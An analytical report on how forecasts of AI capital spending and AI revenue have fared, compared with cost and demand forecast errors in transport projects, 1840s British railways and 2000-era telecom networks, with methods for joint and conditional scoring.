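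The cloud figures look most favorable to the forecast but are the weakest test of it, because they include much besides AI. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) puts Azure's September-quarter sales at an annualized $133 billion. *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts AWS at $184 billion. The AWS figure was already about $132 billion one year earlier, so a forecast that counted all AWS sales would have come true even if AI revenue had stayed small.

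### What a single grade would hide

Averaging the two log errors would make Aschenbrenner look almost exactly right, although each forecast was off by about a factor of two. Using $1 trillion for investment and Microsoft's AI sales for revenue, the errors are +0.69 and −0.79, and their average is −0.05.

The published assessments avoided this mistake by discussing investment and revenue separately, but they treated errors in the two directions differently. Harris called revenue a miss for being too low by a factor of 1.7, while the *Two-Year Scorecard* counts investment of up to twice the forecast as a success. This makes sense for the essay's broad claim that a huge building boom was coming, but less so for the $500 billion figure, which may have been wrong by a larger factor than the revenue figure.

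A single grade would also hide that the essay was more useful for predicting investment than revenue. Someone who used it to decide whether to supply data centres would have done well, since investment in 2026 is probably above the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner forecast. But Microsoft's AI revenue was less than half of the $100 billion a year that a reader would have expected by the summer of 2026. Aschenbrenner did expect investment to "outpace revenue", but by much less than it did.

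The essay can't show that forecasters in general underestimate capex and overestimate revenue. It provides only one outcome for each, both from the same boom, and the revenue error depends partly on a rounding mistake. People also probably keep grading this essay because its boldest predictions about spending came true. Fewer people would have graded an equally detailed essay that predicted a collapse in 2025. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, by contrast, forecast far too little revenue.

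## Did spending and demand forecasts err differently in earlier building booms?

The AI boom has so far produced only a handful of outcomes to test forecasts against, while transport projects have produced hundreds. This is because planners have to estimate what a railway or road will cost and how many people will use it before construction starts.

### Costs and traffic in transport projects

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. They used the estimates made at the time of the decision to build, adjusted for inflation, and expressed each difference as a percentage of the estimate. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), they compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of operation for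 27 rail and 183 road projects.

In the table, a plus sign means the outcome exceeded the forecast. The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures how widely projects varied around the average.

| | Cost: average error | Cost: standard deviation | Traffic: average error | Traffic: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | +45% | 38 | −51% | 28 |
| Road | +20% | 30 | +10% | 44 |

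Rail projects usually cost more than planned and carried far fewer passengers than forecast. Road projects also cost more than planned, but their traffic forecasts were too low about as often as too high. Half of the traffic forecasts for roads missed by more than 20%, and a quarter by more than 40%. Adding a fifth to the typical road cost estimate could have improved it, but no fixed correction would have helped the traffic forecasts much.

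On a log scale, the rail traffic miss (−0.72) is about twice the cost miss (+0.37), although the two look similar as percentages. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports both cost and traffic errors for twelve urban rail projects. On average, they cost 40% more than planned and carried 48% fewer passengers than forecast. A project with both of those errors would cost 2.7 times as much per passenger as planned.

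The rail traffic figures come from a small sample, and they leave out two German projects with unusually high traffic. Including those two projects reduces the average shortfall to 40% and raises the standard deviation to 52. Some researchers have found much smaller cost overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites an average of 7.9% from one study and a range of 0 to 20% from another.

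Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the outcome and shrink with experience. The cost errors did neither over 70 years, so the researchers conclude that lying is the best explanation, though they do not claim final proof. A low cost estimate and a high passenger forecast help a rail project win approval, and some American transit planners admitted in interviews that they had "cooked" their numbers. Honest errors can also produce a persistent bias if officials approve the projects that look cheapest, because they will tend to pick the ones whose costs the planners happened to underestimate.

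The road forecasts failed in a different way. Traffic in Denmark fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters built that weakness into their models. When traffic boomed again in the 1980s, their average error grew from 3% to 55%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this "assumption drag", the continued use of an assumption after the data have contradicted it. The analysts who kept expecting AI capex growth to slow made a similar mistake.

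### Which budget to measure from

The size of a cost overrun depends on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Projects change after the decision to build. A light rail line in Los Angeles, for example, gained safer road crossings, better pavements and new fences, which added to its cost. Critics say that comparing the final cost with the first budget means comparing two different projects.

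Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui are prominent critics of Flyvbjerg's account. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), Love attributes overruns more to changes in a project's scope than to its promoters' behaviour. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) report that managers of the Great Belt and Øresund crossings in Denmark also objected, and wanted overruns measured from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes.

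Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that officials decide from the early estimate, so a later one cannot show whether they were well informed. They add that promoters can make a project look cheap by leaving out safety or environmental work that they will have to add later. The argument continued for years. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) lists a 2019 reply, "On De-bunking 'Fake News' in the Post-Truth Era", by Flyvbjerg and twelve co-authors.

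The same projects can look like overruns or savings, depending on which estimate the final cost is compared with. According to *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013), estimates rose by an average of 19.7% between the decision to build and the start of construction, and the final cost was then 4.5% below the updated estimate.

Flyvbjerg's starting point is right for judging the decision to build, but an overrun measured from it does not prove deception, because additions made in good faith also raise the cost. A bank that lends when construction starts needs the error measured from the later budget in place at that point. For AI capex, scoring forecasts at fixed lead times serves the same purpose.

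### British railways in the 1840s

In the mid-1840s, private investors in Britain paid for a building boom known as the Railway Mania. Their spending peaked at £44 million in 1847, about 7% of the country's economic output. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has reconstructed what the investors expected and what they got.

Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1846, at roughly £20,000 a mile. Consultants called traffic takers forecast the revenue by counting the coaches along a proposed route, estimating the number of passengers, and assuming that twice as many would take the train. The table takes the actual cost per mile from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) and the other figures from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

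| | Planned | Actual by the end of 1850 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of new line | 8,000 | 4,000 | −0.69 |
| Cost per mile | £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 | +0.41 to +0.69 |
| Total cost | £160 million | £120 million to £160 million | −0.29 to 0 |
| Yearly revenue from the 4,000 miles built | £9.1 million | £5 million to £6 million | −0.60 to −0.42 |

The plans for total spending were fairly accurate, but only because the companies built half the railway at up to twice the price. The revenue forecast was too high even for the lines that opened. (Comparing the forecast for all 8,000 miles with revenue from 4,000 would make it look worse than it was.)

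The East Anglian Railway cost more and earned less than its promoters promised. They promised a cost of £8,786 a mile and yearly revenue of £1,070 a mile. By the end of 1848, the line had cost £18,342 a mile, a log error of +0.74. In 1855 it was still earning only £687 a mile, a log error of −0.44.

Many investors hoped for more than the traffic takers had forecast. Odlyzko calculates that the industry would have needed £30 million to £60 million of revenue a year by about 1850 to pay the 10% dividends they wanted, depending on how much the companies built. This range is required revenue, not a forecast. Actual revenue was £12.7 million in 1850 and £26.4 million in 1860, still below the low end of the range ten years later.

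Investors could have known about the cost problem before the boom began. Six prominent railways planned in 1836 had cost 204% of their estimates by 1843, and people in the industry knew that estimates routinely left out predictable expenses.

Investors could have worked out the revenue problem from public figures. An 1838 book had estimated that Britain's coach passengers travelled about 358 million miles in 1834. If that distance doubled, as the traffic takers assumed, and passengers paid their usual fare of two old pence a mile (a pound was 240 pence), revenue would be about £6 million a year. If goods brought in the same share of revenue as in 1845, the total would have been less than £10 million, even with a railway beside every main road. Economic growth would have added to that, but an investor in 1845 had no good reason to expect it to triple revenue in five years.

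Investors missed this partly because they looked at passenger numbers instead of revenue. Odlyzko cites a pamphlet reporting that 13 established railways carried 2.3 times as many passengers in 1846 as their promoters had forecast. But the passengers took shorter trips than expected and often paid less per mile, so revenue on the older lines only roughly matched the forecasts. Investors concluded that the traffic takers were too cautious and trusted the new forecasts too much.

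### Telephone networks around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent heavily on networks to carry internet traffic. Many people in the industry believed this traffic was doubling every 100 days. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, traces the claim to an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper, which attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic.

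*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that traffic on the main American networks doubled about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, or more than twelvefold growth a year, but had roughly doubled each year since then. It estimated traffic at 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000, an eight- to ninefold increase. A forecast that traffic would double every 100 days over those three years would have predicted a nearly 2,000-fold increase. That is too high by a factor of more than 200, a log error of about −5.4.

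Spending rose with the optimism. In *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, McCarthy (2004) reports that the telephone industry's yearly investment averaged 18% of the value of its existing equipment from 1970 to 1996, then reached almost 33% in 2000. McCarthy calculates that the industry's profits would have had to grow by 8.7% to 10.1% a year to justify that increase, compared with 3.5% previously. The Economic Policy Institute reports that local telephone carriers then cut their capital spending by about half from its 2000 peak. A forecast that spending would stay at the peak would have had a log error of −0.69 at the bottom of the slump.

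The traffic error was therefore much larger than the spending error, but even a correct traffic forecast could have led to a revenue forecast that was too high. In 2000, revenue from businesses' internet connections at WorldCom, which owned UUNET, rose 56% to $2.5 billion, while overall internet traffic roughly doubled.

Coffman and Odlyzko reported the slower growth in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, a paper written in early 1998, two years before the crash. The paper also showed that telephone calls were growing by only about 8% a year and private data lines by 15% to 20%, so even the true internet growth rate did not apply to a carrier's whole network. But the myth of faster growth persisted. Odlyzko's 2000 article *Internet growth* quotes a former head of the US communications regulator as writing that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

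Many people also believed that customers would quickly fill any new capacity. In May 1998, Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Its press release gave the impression that traffic had almost doubled too, but its daily statistics showed an increase of less than a third.

### What carries over to AI

In both private booms, people mistook heavy use for high revenue. A forecaster can make the same mistake with AI by assuming that revenue will grow as fast as weekly users or tokens. The telephone case also shows the risk of extending recent growth, a method that worked well for AI capex in 2025 and 2026. It stopped working for internet traffic after two years of extremely fast growth.

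The transport cost figures apply less well to AI capex forecasts. When a railway costs 45% more than planned, its owner has usually paid more for roughly the same railway. AI capex forecasts were too low mainly because companies bought more equipment than analysts expected, so adding 45% to a hyperscaler's budget would correct for a different problem. The transport data would be more useful for checking the budget of a single data centre.

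The incentives also differ. A city competing for a government grant gains by making its project look cheap. A hyperscaler that pays for its own data centres has less reason to understate their cost to the public, and the financial analysts who made most of the AI capex forecasts have no project to get approved.

Private companies that need outside money are closer to the railway promoters. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it said in its prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. An AI lab or data centre developer that is raising money has a similar reason to present its costs and revenue favourably. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had too few private projects to test whether private forecasts are better or worse than public ones.

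The railways of the 1840s and the telephone networks are also a biased sample, because people remember them for ending badly. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the British railway boom of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable. The railways' cost forecasts were far too low, but the six railways planned in 1836 earned 80% of their forecast revenue by 1843. Odlyzko estimates that revenue came within 5% to 10% of the forecasts around 1845.

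Demand forecasts can also be much too low. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey predicted that there would be 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was about 100 million, a log error of +4.8. The survey forecast of AI labs' revenue for 2025 was also too low, but by much less.

The biggest difference between the earlier booms and AI is how long the assets last. The railways' revenue doubled between 1850 and 1860, when much of the track from the 1840s was still in use. McCarthy assumes that telephone equipment loses 15% of its value a year, which leaves about a fifth after ten years. AI chips with a useful life of five or six years would be worth almost nothing by then, so their first owner would gain little from a revenue forecast that came true ten years late. Buildings and power connections stay useful for longer. A surplus of chips should also clear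 faster than a surplus of track, because owners can stop replacing old chips.

### Using past errors to widen a range

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which uses the results of similar past projects to correct a new forecast. A forecaster collects past forecasts of the same quantity made at a similar lead time, measures how far each outcome was from its forecast, and uses those errors to adjust the new figure.

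Suppose planners estimate that a project will cost $1 billion and carry 10 million passengers or vehicles a year. The table applies the average errors and standard deviations from the transport studies to these estimates. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, with 80% of outcomes within 1.28 standard deviations of the average.

| | Planners' figure | 80% range from past errors |
|---|---|---|
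| Rail cost | $1 billion | $0.96 billion to $1.93 billion |
| Rail traffic | 10 million | 1.3 million to 8.5 million |
| Road cost | $1 billion | $0.82 billion to $1.59 billion |
| Road traffic | 10 million | 5.3 million to 16.6 million |

The planners' figure for rail traffic lies outside its own range, so it needs a large correction as well as a wider range. The range for road traffic is wide, but the planners' figure is close to the middle of it.

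The bell curve is only an approximation, and it puts the low end for rail traffic below zero if the calculation includes the two German rail projects. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the actual log errors are a better choice because they can never produce a negative number of passengers.

There are too few past errors in AI forecasts to sort in this way, so a forecaster has to borrow from older cases. Analysts' start-of-year capex forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 had log errors of +0.27, +0.36 and, provisionally, +0.35. Applied to a $1 trillion forecast of next year's capex by a named group of companies, those errors would put the outcome between $1.31 trillion and $1.43 trillion. That range is much too narrow, because the boom continued in all three years.

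The forecaster could allow a 20% chance that the boom ends. In that case, spending might land anywhere between half the forecast, as happened to the telephone carriers, and the full $1 trillion. Spending then has a 10% chance of falling below $750 billion, which becomes the low end of an 80% range. The high end stays at $1.43 trillion. The 20% is a judgement, and lowering it to 10% would raise the low end to $1 trillion.

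There is even less evidence for AI revenue. If the forecast is $100 billion for several named labs together, the AI Digest survey can supply the high end of a range. Its forecast, made about a year ahead, had a log error of +0.64, and an error of the same size and direction would put the outcome at $190 billion. For the low end, the forecaster could use the worse railway error of −0.60, which gives $55 billion. This range is rough and not a true 80% range, because the railway forecasts looked further ahead and covered a different industry.

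The top of the revenue range is about 3.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.9 times for capex. The capex range lies mostly above its forecast, while the revenue range is roughly symmetric around its forecast on a log scale. Using the same percentage margin above and below both forecasts would miss these differences.

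## When do the two forecasts have to be tested together?

A lender needs to forecast capex and revenue together, because it gets its money back only if a data centre earns enough to cover what the owner spent on it. Suppose a bank is considering a $1 billion loan to a data centre builder. The bank expects to lose 40% of the loan if industry capex is high and AI revenue is low, and nothing otherwise. Two forecasters each put the chance of high capex at 50% and the chance of high AI revenue at 50%. The "independent" forecaster treats the two as unrelated, while the "linked" forecaster expects them to rise or fall together.

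| Outcome | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| High capex, high revenue | 25% | 40% |
| High capex, low revenue | 25% | 10% |
| Low capex, high revenue | 25% | 10% |
| Low capex, low revenue | 25% | 40% |

The bank's expected loss is $100 million if the independent forecaster is right and $40 million if the linked forecaster is. Scoring the two quantities separately can't show which forecaster is right, because both gave the same probabilities for each quantity and will get the same scores whatever happens. Shareholders have the same problem, as does a government that gives data centres a tax break now and counts on taxing their profits later.

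Capex and revenue also affect each other, so one mistake can spoil both forecasts.

### Revenue pays for capex

The hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Epoch AI extended the recent growth of that cash (23% a year) and of capex (70% a year) for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. On those trends, the five companies' combined spending on property and equipment would exceed the cash from their operations starting around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it in 2026, while Alphabet and Meta would reach it during 2027 and Microsoft in late 2028. The combined date moves by about a quarter depending on which quarters are included in the trend.

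Companies that reach the crossing point can keep building by using their savings, borrowing or selling shares, but from then on outsiders have to believe that the spending will pay off. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports an analyst's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. If that period starts in 2026, the total looks low, because the companies' guidance for 2026 and the consensus for 2027 already add up to about $1.66 trillion.

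Oracle brought in $23 billion of operating cash in the quarter to August 2026 but was $5 billion short after capex. Its operating cash exceeded the quarter's revenue, which 龙 gives as $19.3 billion, most likely because customers paid in advance for computing they will receive later. An advance payment is closer to a loan from the customer than to a sale, so a trend in operating cash can partly reflect financing. 龙 also reports that Oracle expects net cash capex of at most $70 billion for the fiscal year, although its total capex guidance is $90 billion to $95 billion.

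CoreWeave, a neocloud, has no older business to fund its spending. It expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capex in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its third-quarter interest bill was $846 million, against operating income of $207 million.

CoreWeave's borrowing costs depend heavily on how certain its revenue is. Some of its bonds recently yielded more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*), and the company says it will not issue more unsecured parent-company debt at such rates. It is arranging a loan tied to customer contracts instead. Early talks suggested a rate of 7% to 7.5%, at which annual interest on $10 billion would be about $0.7 billion, compared with $1.6 billion at 16%.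 The rate is lower partly because the loan gives lenders a stronger legal claim, but also because the contracts promise revenue.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects most of the money for 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia. In the third quarter, customers advanced the company $2.1 billion, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Anyone forecasting CoreWeave's 2027 capex therefore has to forecast whether its customers will pay early, which AI labs will find easier if their sales are growing.

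### Capacity limits revenue

Intrator told analysts in August 2026 that CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune (2026). By November, the company was "largely sold out through 2027", as Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*.

Prices support these claims, though executives have an obvious reason to make them. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use in the quarter to August. Kovar (2026) reports in *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* that when contracts expired, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity at a 20% premium. Most of those chips were at least four years old. CoreWeave's prices for older Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the hourly price of AI chips had already risen about 30%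 by May, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

Some investors nevertheless cut their spending forecasts. The day after CoreWeave's November results, Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said that data centre spending through 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion she had been projecting. Thoelcke argues that a lower spending forecast and a shortage of computing can both be right. That is true, but anyone who halves a capex forecast while computing is sold out should normally lower the forecast of cloud revenue as well. In simplified form:

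revenue = price × the smaller of capacity and demand

Suppose a forecaster expects a cloud company to have 10 gigawatts of capacity next year and to rent out all of it for $10 billion a gigawatt, earning $100 billion. The table shows three ways the year could turn out differently.

| | Capacity, GW | Demand, GW | Price per GW, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Log error for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
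| Forecast | 10 | 12 | 10 | 100 | |
| Construction delay | 8 | 12 | 10 | 80 | −0.22 |
| Construction delay, and the shortage raises prices | 8 | 12 | 11.5 | 92 | −0.08 |
| Weak demand | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80 | −0.22 |

The delay and the weak demand produce the same revenue error. But in the case of the delay, the forecaster predicted demand correctly and needs to predict construction times better. Someone looking only at the revenue score might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had overestimated demand.

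The limit is looser for AI labs than for cloud companies, because a lab can outbid other users for existing computers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. As their share rises, their revenue will depend more on total capex.

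Someone else's capex may limit a cloud company's revenue. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts to "uncouple" Oracle's capex from its growth. Oracle had just signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts that needed no extra capital from it, partly because customers can bring their own hardware. Its revenue could therefore grow much faster than its capex would suggest. A test of whether capacity limits a cloud company's revenue has to count the capex of everyone who equips its data centres.

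"Sold out" also doesn't mean that the final customers have paid, because CoreWeave's buyers include labs and other cloud companies.

### Contracts keep spending going

Anthropic has promised to buy or lease $900.9 billion of computing and related equipment, according to the 10 November 2026 version of its share-sale filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports when the money is due. The last column of the table shows each amount spread evenly over its period.

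| Period | Due, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | 30 |

The commitments are largest from late 2027 to 2030, when they alone average 45% more a year than Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. To keep to that share from late 2027 to 2030, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year. That is close to what it reportedly expects for 2028, so its contracts and revenue projection are roughly consistent, but if one failed, the other would too.

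Anthropic has to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. It has also committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033, but can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic's table of commitments leaves out the extra Google computing planned from 2028, so the true total is probably higher.

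Anthropic could keep paying for some time after a bad year. At the end of September it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice what falls due in the first twelve months. If its revenue stopped growing in 2027, Google and Amazon would still have good reason to finish the data centres it has ordered. Forecasts of their capex could then be right while forecasts of Anthropic's revenue were much too high. OpenAI, which has also ordered years of computing, may be an earlier test because its revenue in November 2026 was already below its own outlook.

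The contracts delay the effect of weak revenue on spending but can't prevent it. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A supplier whose largest customer can't pay will probably renegotiate and build less. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid according to use. It is trying to match its revenue more closely to its commitments by offering lower prices to businesses that sign fixed contracts for several years.

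Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it still does, its commitments imply that management sees roughly a 90% chance of being able to pay for them. An outsider can't turn that into a revenue figure, because Anthropic can also pay from savings or new share sales. But it does suggest that Anthropic could make large commitments without counting on its most likely revenue forecast, let alone an optimistic one.

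### Forecasts with a condition

A forecaster who thinks that revenue depends on capex can make a conditional forecast, such as "If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend at least $1 trillion in 2027, there is a 70% chance that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic will exceed $250 billion that December." If the four companies spend that much, the forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.09 if the run rate exceeds $250 billion and 0.49 if it doesn't. If they spend less than $1 trillion, the forecast isn't scored.

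A forecast whose condition isn't met must not count as a success or a failure. Gartner's impairment forecast, for example, will get no score if AI providers cut their spending. If such forecasts counted as successes, someone could build an excellent record by attaching wild predictions to unlikely conditions. With ten forecasts whose conditions each have a 10% chance of being met, about nine would count as correct without any test.

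Forecasters can still avoid being tested by choosing conditions that are unlikely to be met. A good rule is to require a revenue forecast for each possible result of the condition, here capex above and below $1 trillion, so that one of the two is certain to be scored. The definition of capex also matters, because including finance leases could by itself put the four companies' total for 2027 above $1 trillion.

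Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. A forecaster may expect high revenue in years of high capex only because strong demand raises both. A government that subsidised data centres to push capex above $1 trillion wouldn't necessarily get the higher revenue, even if the forecast had an excellent record.

### Forecasts of both at once

The two forecasters the bank consulted gave joint forecasts, with a probability for each combination of capex and revenue. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, can distinguish the two forecasts. Scores closer to zero are better.

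| Outcome | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Both high or both low | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 |
| One high and the other low | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | ln 0.10 = −2.30 |

If capex and revenue both turn out high, both forecasters score ln 0.5 = −0.69 on each quantity separately, but the linked forecaster has the better joint score. If one is high and the other low, the linked forecaster loses about twice as much as they would have gained from a match. On average, the linked forecast does better only if the two quantities match in more than about 66% of years.

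A joint score also splits into two parts:

ln P(capex and revenue) = ln P(capex) + ln P(revenue, given capex)

The linked forecaster gave high capex a probability of 0.5, and high revenue a probability of 0.8 if capex was high. The score of −0.92 is therefore the sum of −0.69 for capex and about −0.22 for revenue given capex. The independent forecaster gets −0.69 for each part. The scores differ only because the two forecasters had different beliefs about how capex and revenue are connected.

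The forecasters have to agree beforehand on a dividing line between "high" and "low". A published forecast from the start of the year is a reasonable choice, because roughly half of outcomes should exceed it if it is unbiased. The table uses such forecasts for 2025 and, provisionally, 2026. Capex was higher than analysts expected in both years, but the result for revenue depends on whose revenue is counted.

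| Year | Revenue forecast used as the dividing line | Capex | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI Digest survey, for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | High | High |
| 2026 | One survey participant, for the same three labs | High | High |
| 2026 | OpenAI's own outlook for November | High | Low |
| 2026 | Aschenbrenner's $100 billion run rate, applied to Microsoft | High | Low |

(Aschenbrenner's forecast dates from 2024 rather than the start of 2026, so the last row is less comparable.)

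Both years match when revenue is measured as the three labs' combined total. The linked forecaster gave that pair of results a probability of 0.40 × 0.40 and the independent forecaster 0.25 × 0.25, so the evidence weakly favours the linked forecaster, by 2.56 to 1. If OpenAI's revenue replaces the combined figure for 2026, the linked forecaster's probability falls to 0.40 × 0.10, and the evidence slightly favours the independent forecaster instead. Two years are far too few to settle how closely capex and revenue move together.

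The four probabilities also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks, so one-year and five-year forecasts need separate sets. Over the next year, long contracts make it quite possible for capex to be high while a lab's revenue is low. Over five years that combination is harder to sustain, because companies that spend more than they earn eventually run out of cash or willing lenders.

Sorting outcomes into four cells ignores how large the misses were. Gneiting and Raftery describe the energy score, which accounts for size and extends the continuous ranked probability score to several quantities at once. It requires a full joint distribution, which few people who publish forecasts of AI capex or revenue have stated, but it is easy to ask them for a probability for each of the four cells.

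### The investment realisation function

Economists studied a similar connection in the 1950s, when they had survey data on how much American companies planned to invest and how much they expected to sell. Franco Modigliani and H. M. Weingartner, in *Forecasting Uses of Anticipatory Data on Investment and Sales* (1958), treated a company's investment plan as its best response to the sales it expected at the time. If sales then differ from that expectation, the company has a reason to depart from the plan. They called the relationship between the two gaps a realisation function. In logs, a simple version is:

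ln(actual capex ÷ planned capex) = a + b × ln(actual sales ÷ expected sales) + other causes

Both ratios are log errors in the company's own forecasts. The number *a* is how much the company overspends its plan when sales match its forecast, so it measures habitually cautious guidance. The number *b* measures how strongly capex responds to a sales surprise. If *b* is 0.5, sales 10% above forecast raise capex by about 5% relative to plan.

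Estimating this for AI companies would start with each company's capex guidance at the beginning of the year, its expected cloud or AI revenue on the same date, and both outcomes. Suppose four companies had these log errors in one year:

| Company | Sales surprise | Capex surprise |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| B | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| C | 0 | +0.10 |
| D | −0.05 | 0 |

The best-fitting straight line has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.56. But the points lie far from the line, and the 95% range for *b* runs from about −1.6 to +2.8. The data are consistent with companies raising investment strongly when sales are good, leaving it unchanged, or even cutting it.

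Collecting more years of data would add fewer independent observations than rows. Five hyperscalers over four years give twenty rows, but the same boom affects all five companies. If their surprises have a correlation of 0.8 within each year, the twenty rows carry about as much information as five independent ones. Comparing companies only with one another within a year removes the shared part, but it also discards most of the information, because the companies shared the largest surprises of this boom.

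Component prices and late deliveries can also distort a joint test. If Amazon's cloud sales beat expectations in 2026, a simple regression would wrongly attribute to them the rise in capex caused by higher memory chip prices. Late deliveries from suppliers would make Microsoft's investment look unresponsive to demand. Measuring investment in chips or gigawatts instead of dollars would remove the price effect, but companies rarely publish plans in those units.

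The shortage of capacity also means that capex can drive sales, as well as the reverse. If a company opens a data centre three months early, its capex and sales may both exceed the plan, but the sales did not cause the capex. New orders are a better measure of demand than sales when the market is sold out. Orders can also mislead, as with the Oracle contracts that needed no extra capital from Oracle. Revenue from those contracts will reportedly start in fiscal 2028 or later.

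When one AI company's revenue differs from the forecast, another company's investment often changes. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional computing, according to Epoch AI. The response to Anthropic's sales will therefore appear largely in Amazon's and Google's capex, possibly a year or more later. A useful version of the function would pair each lab's revenue surprise with its suppliers' capex surprises in later years. The boom has not yet produced a long enough record for this, but Anthropic's published accounts now make it possible to start one.

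### Finding the cause of a joint failure

Supporters of separate scoring can accept everything above and still object that a joint test gives little help in correcting a forecast. Suppose the linked forecaster persuades the bank to lend, and the year ends with high capex and low revenue. The joint score is −2.30 whether higher memory prices pushed capex just over the dividing line or companies built twice as much as anyone expected. The score is also the same whether revenue fell short by 5% or by half.

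The separate scores show how large each miss was and help trace it to the starting figure, growth or prices. If memory prices caused the capex miss, the bank should ask for better cost forecasts. If customers moved from the borrower's main tenant to a rival lab, the bank should examine the building's tenants more closely. The separate errors are also the data needed to estimate the realisation function.
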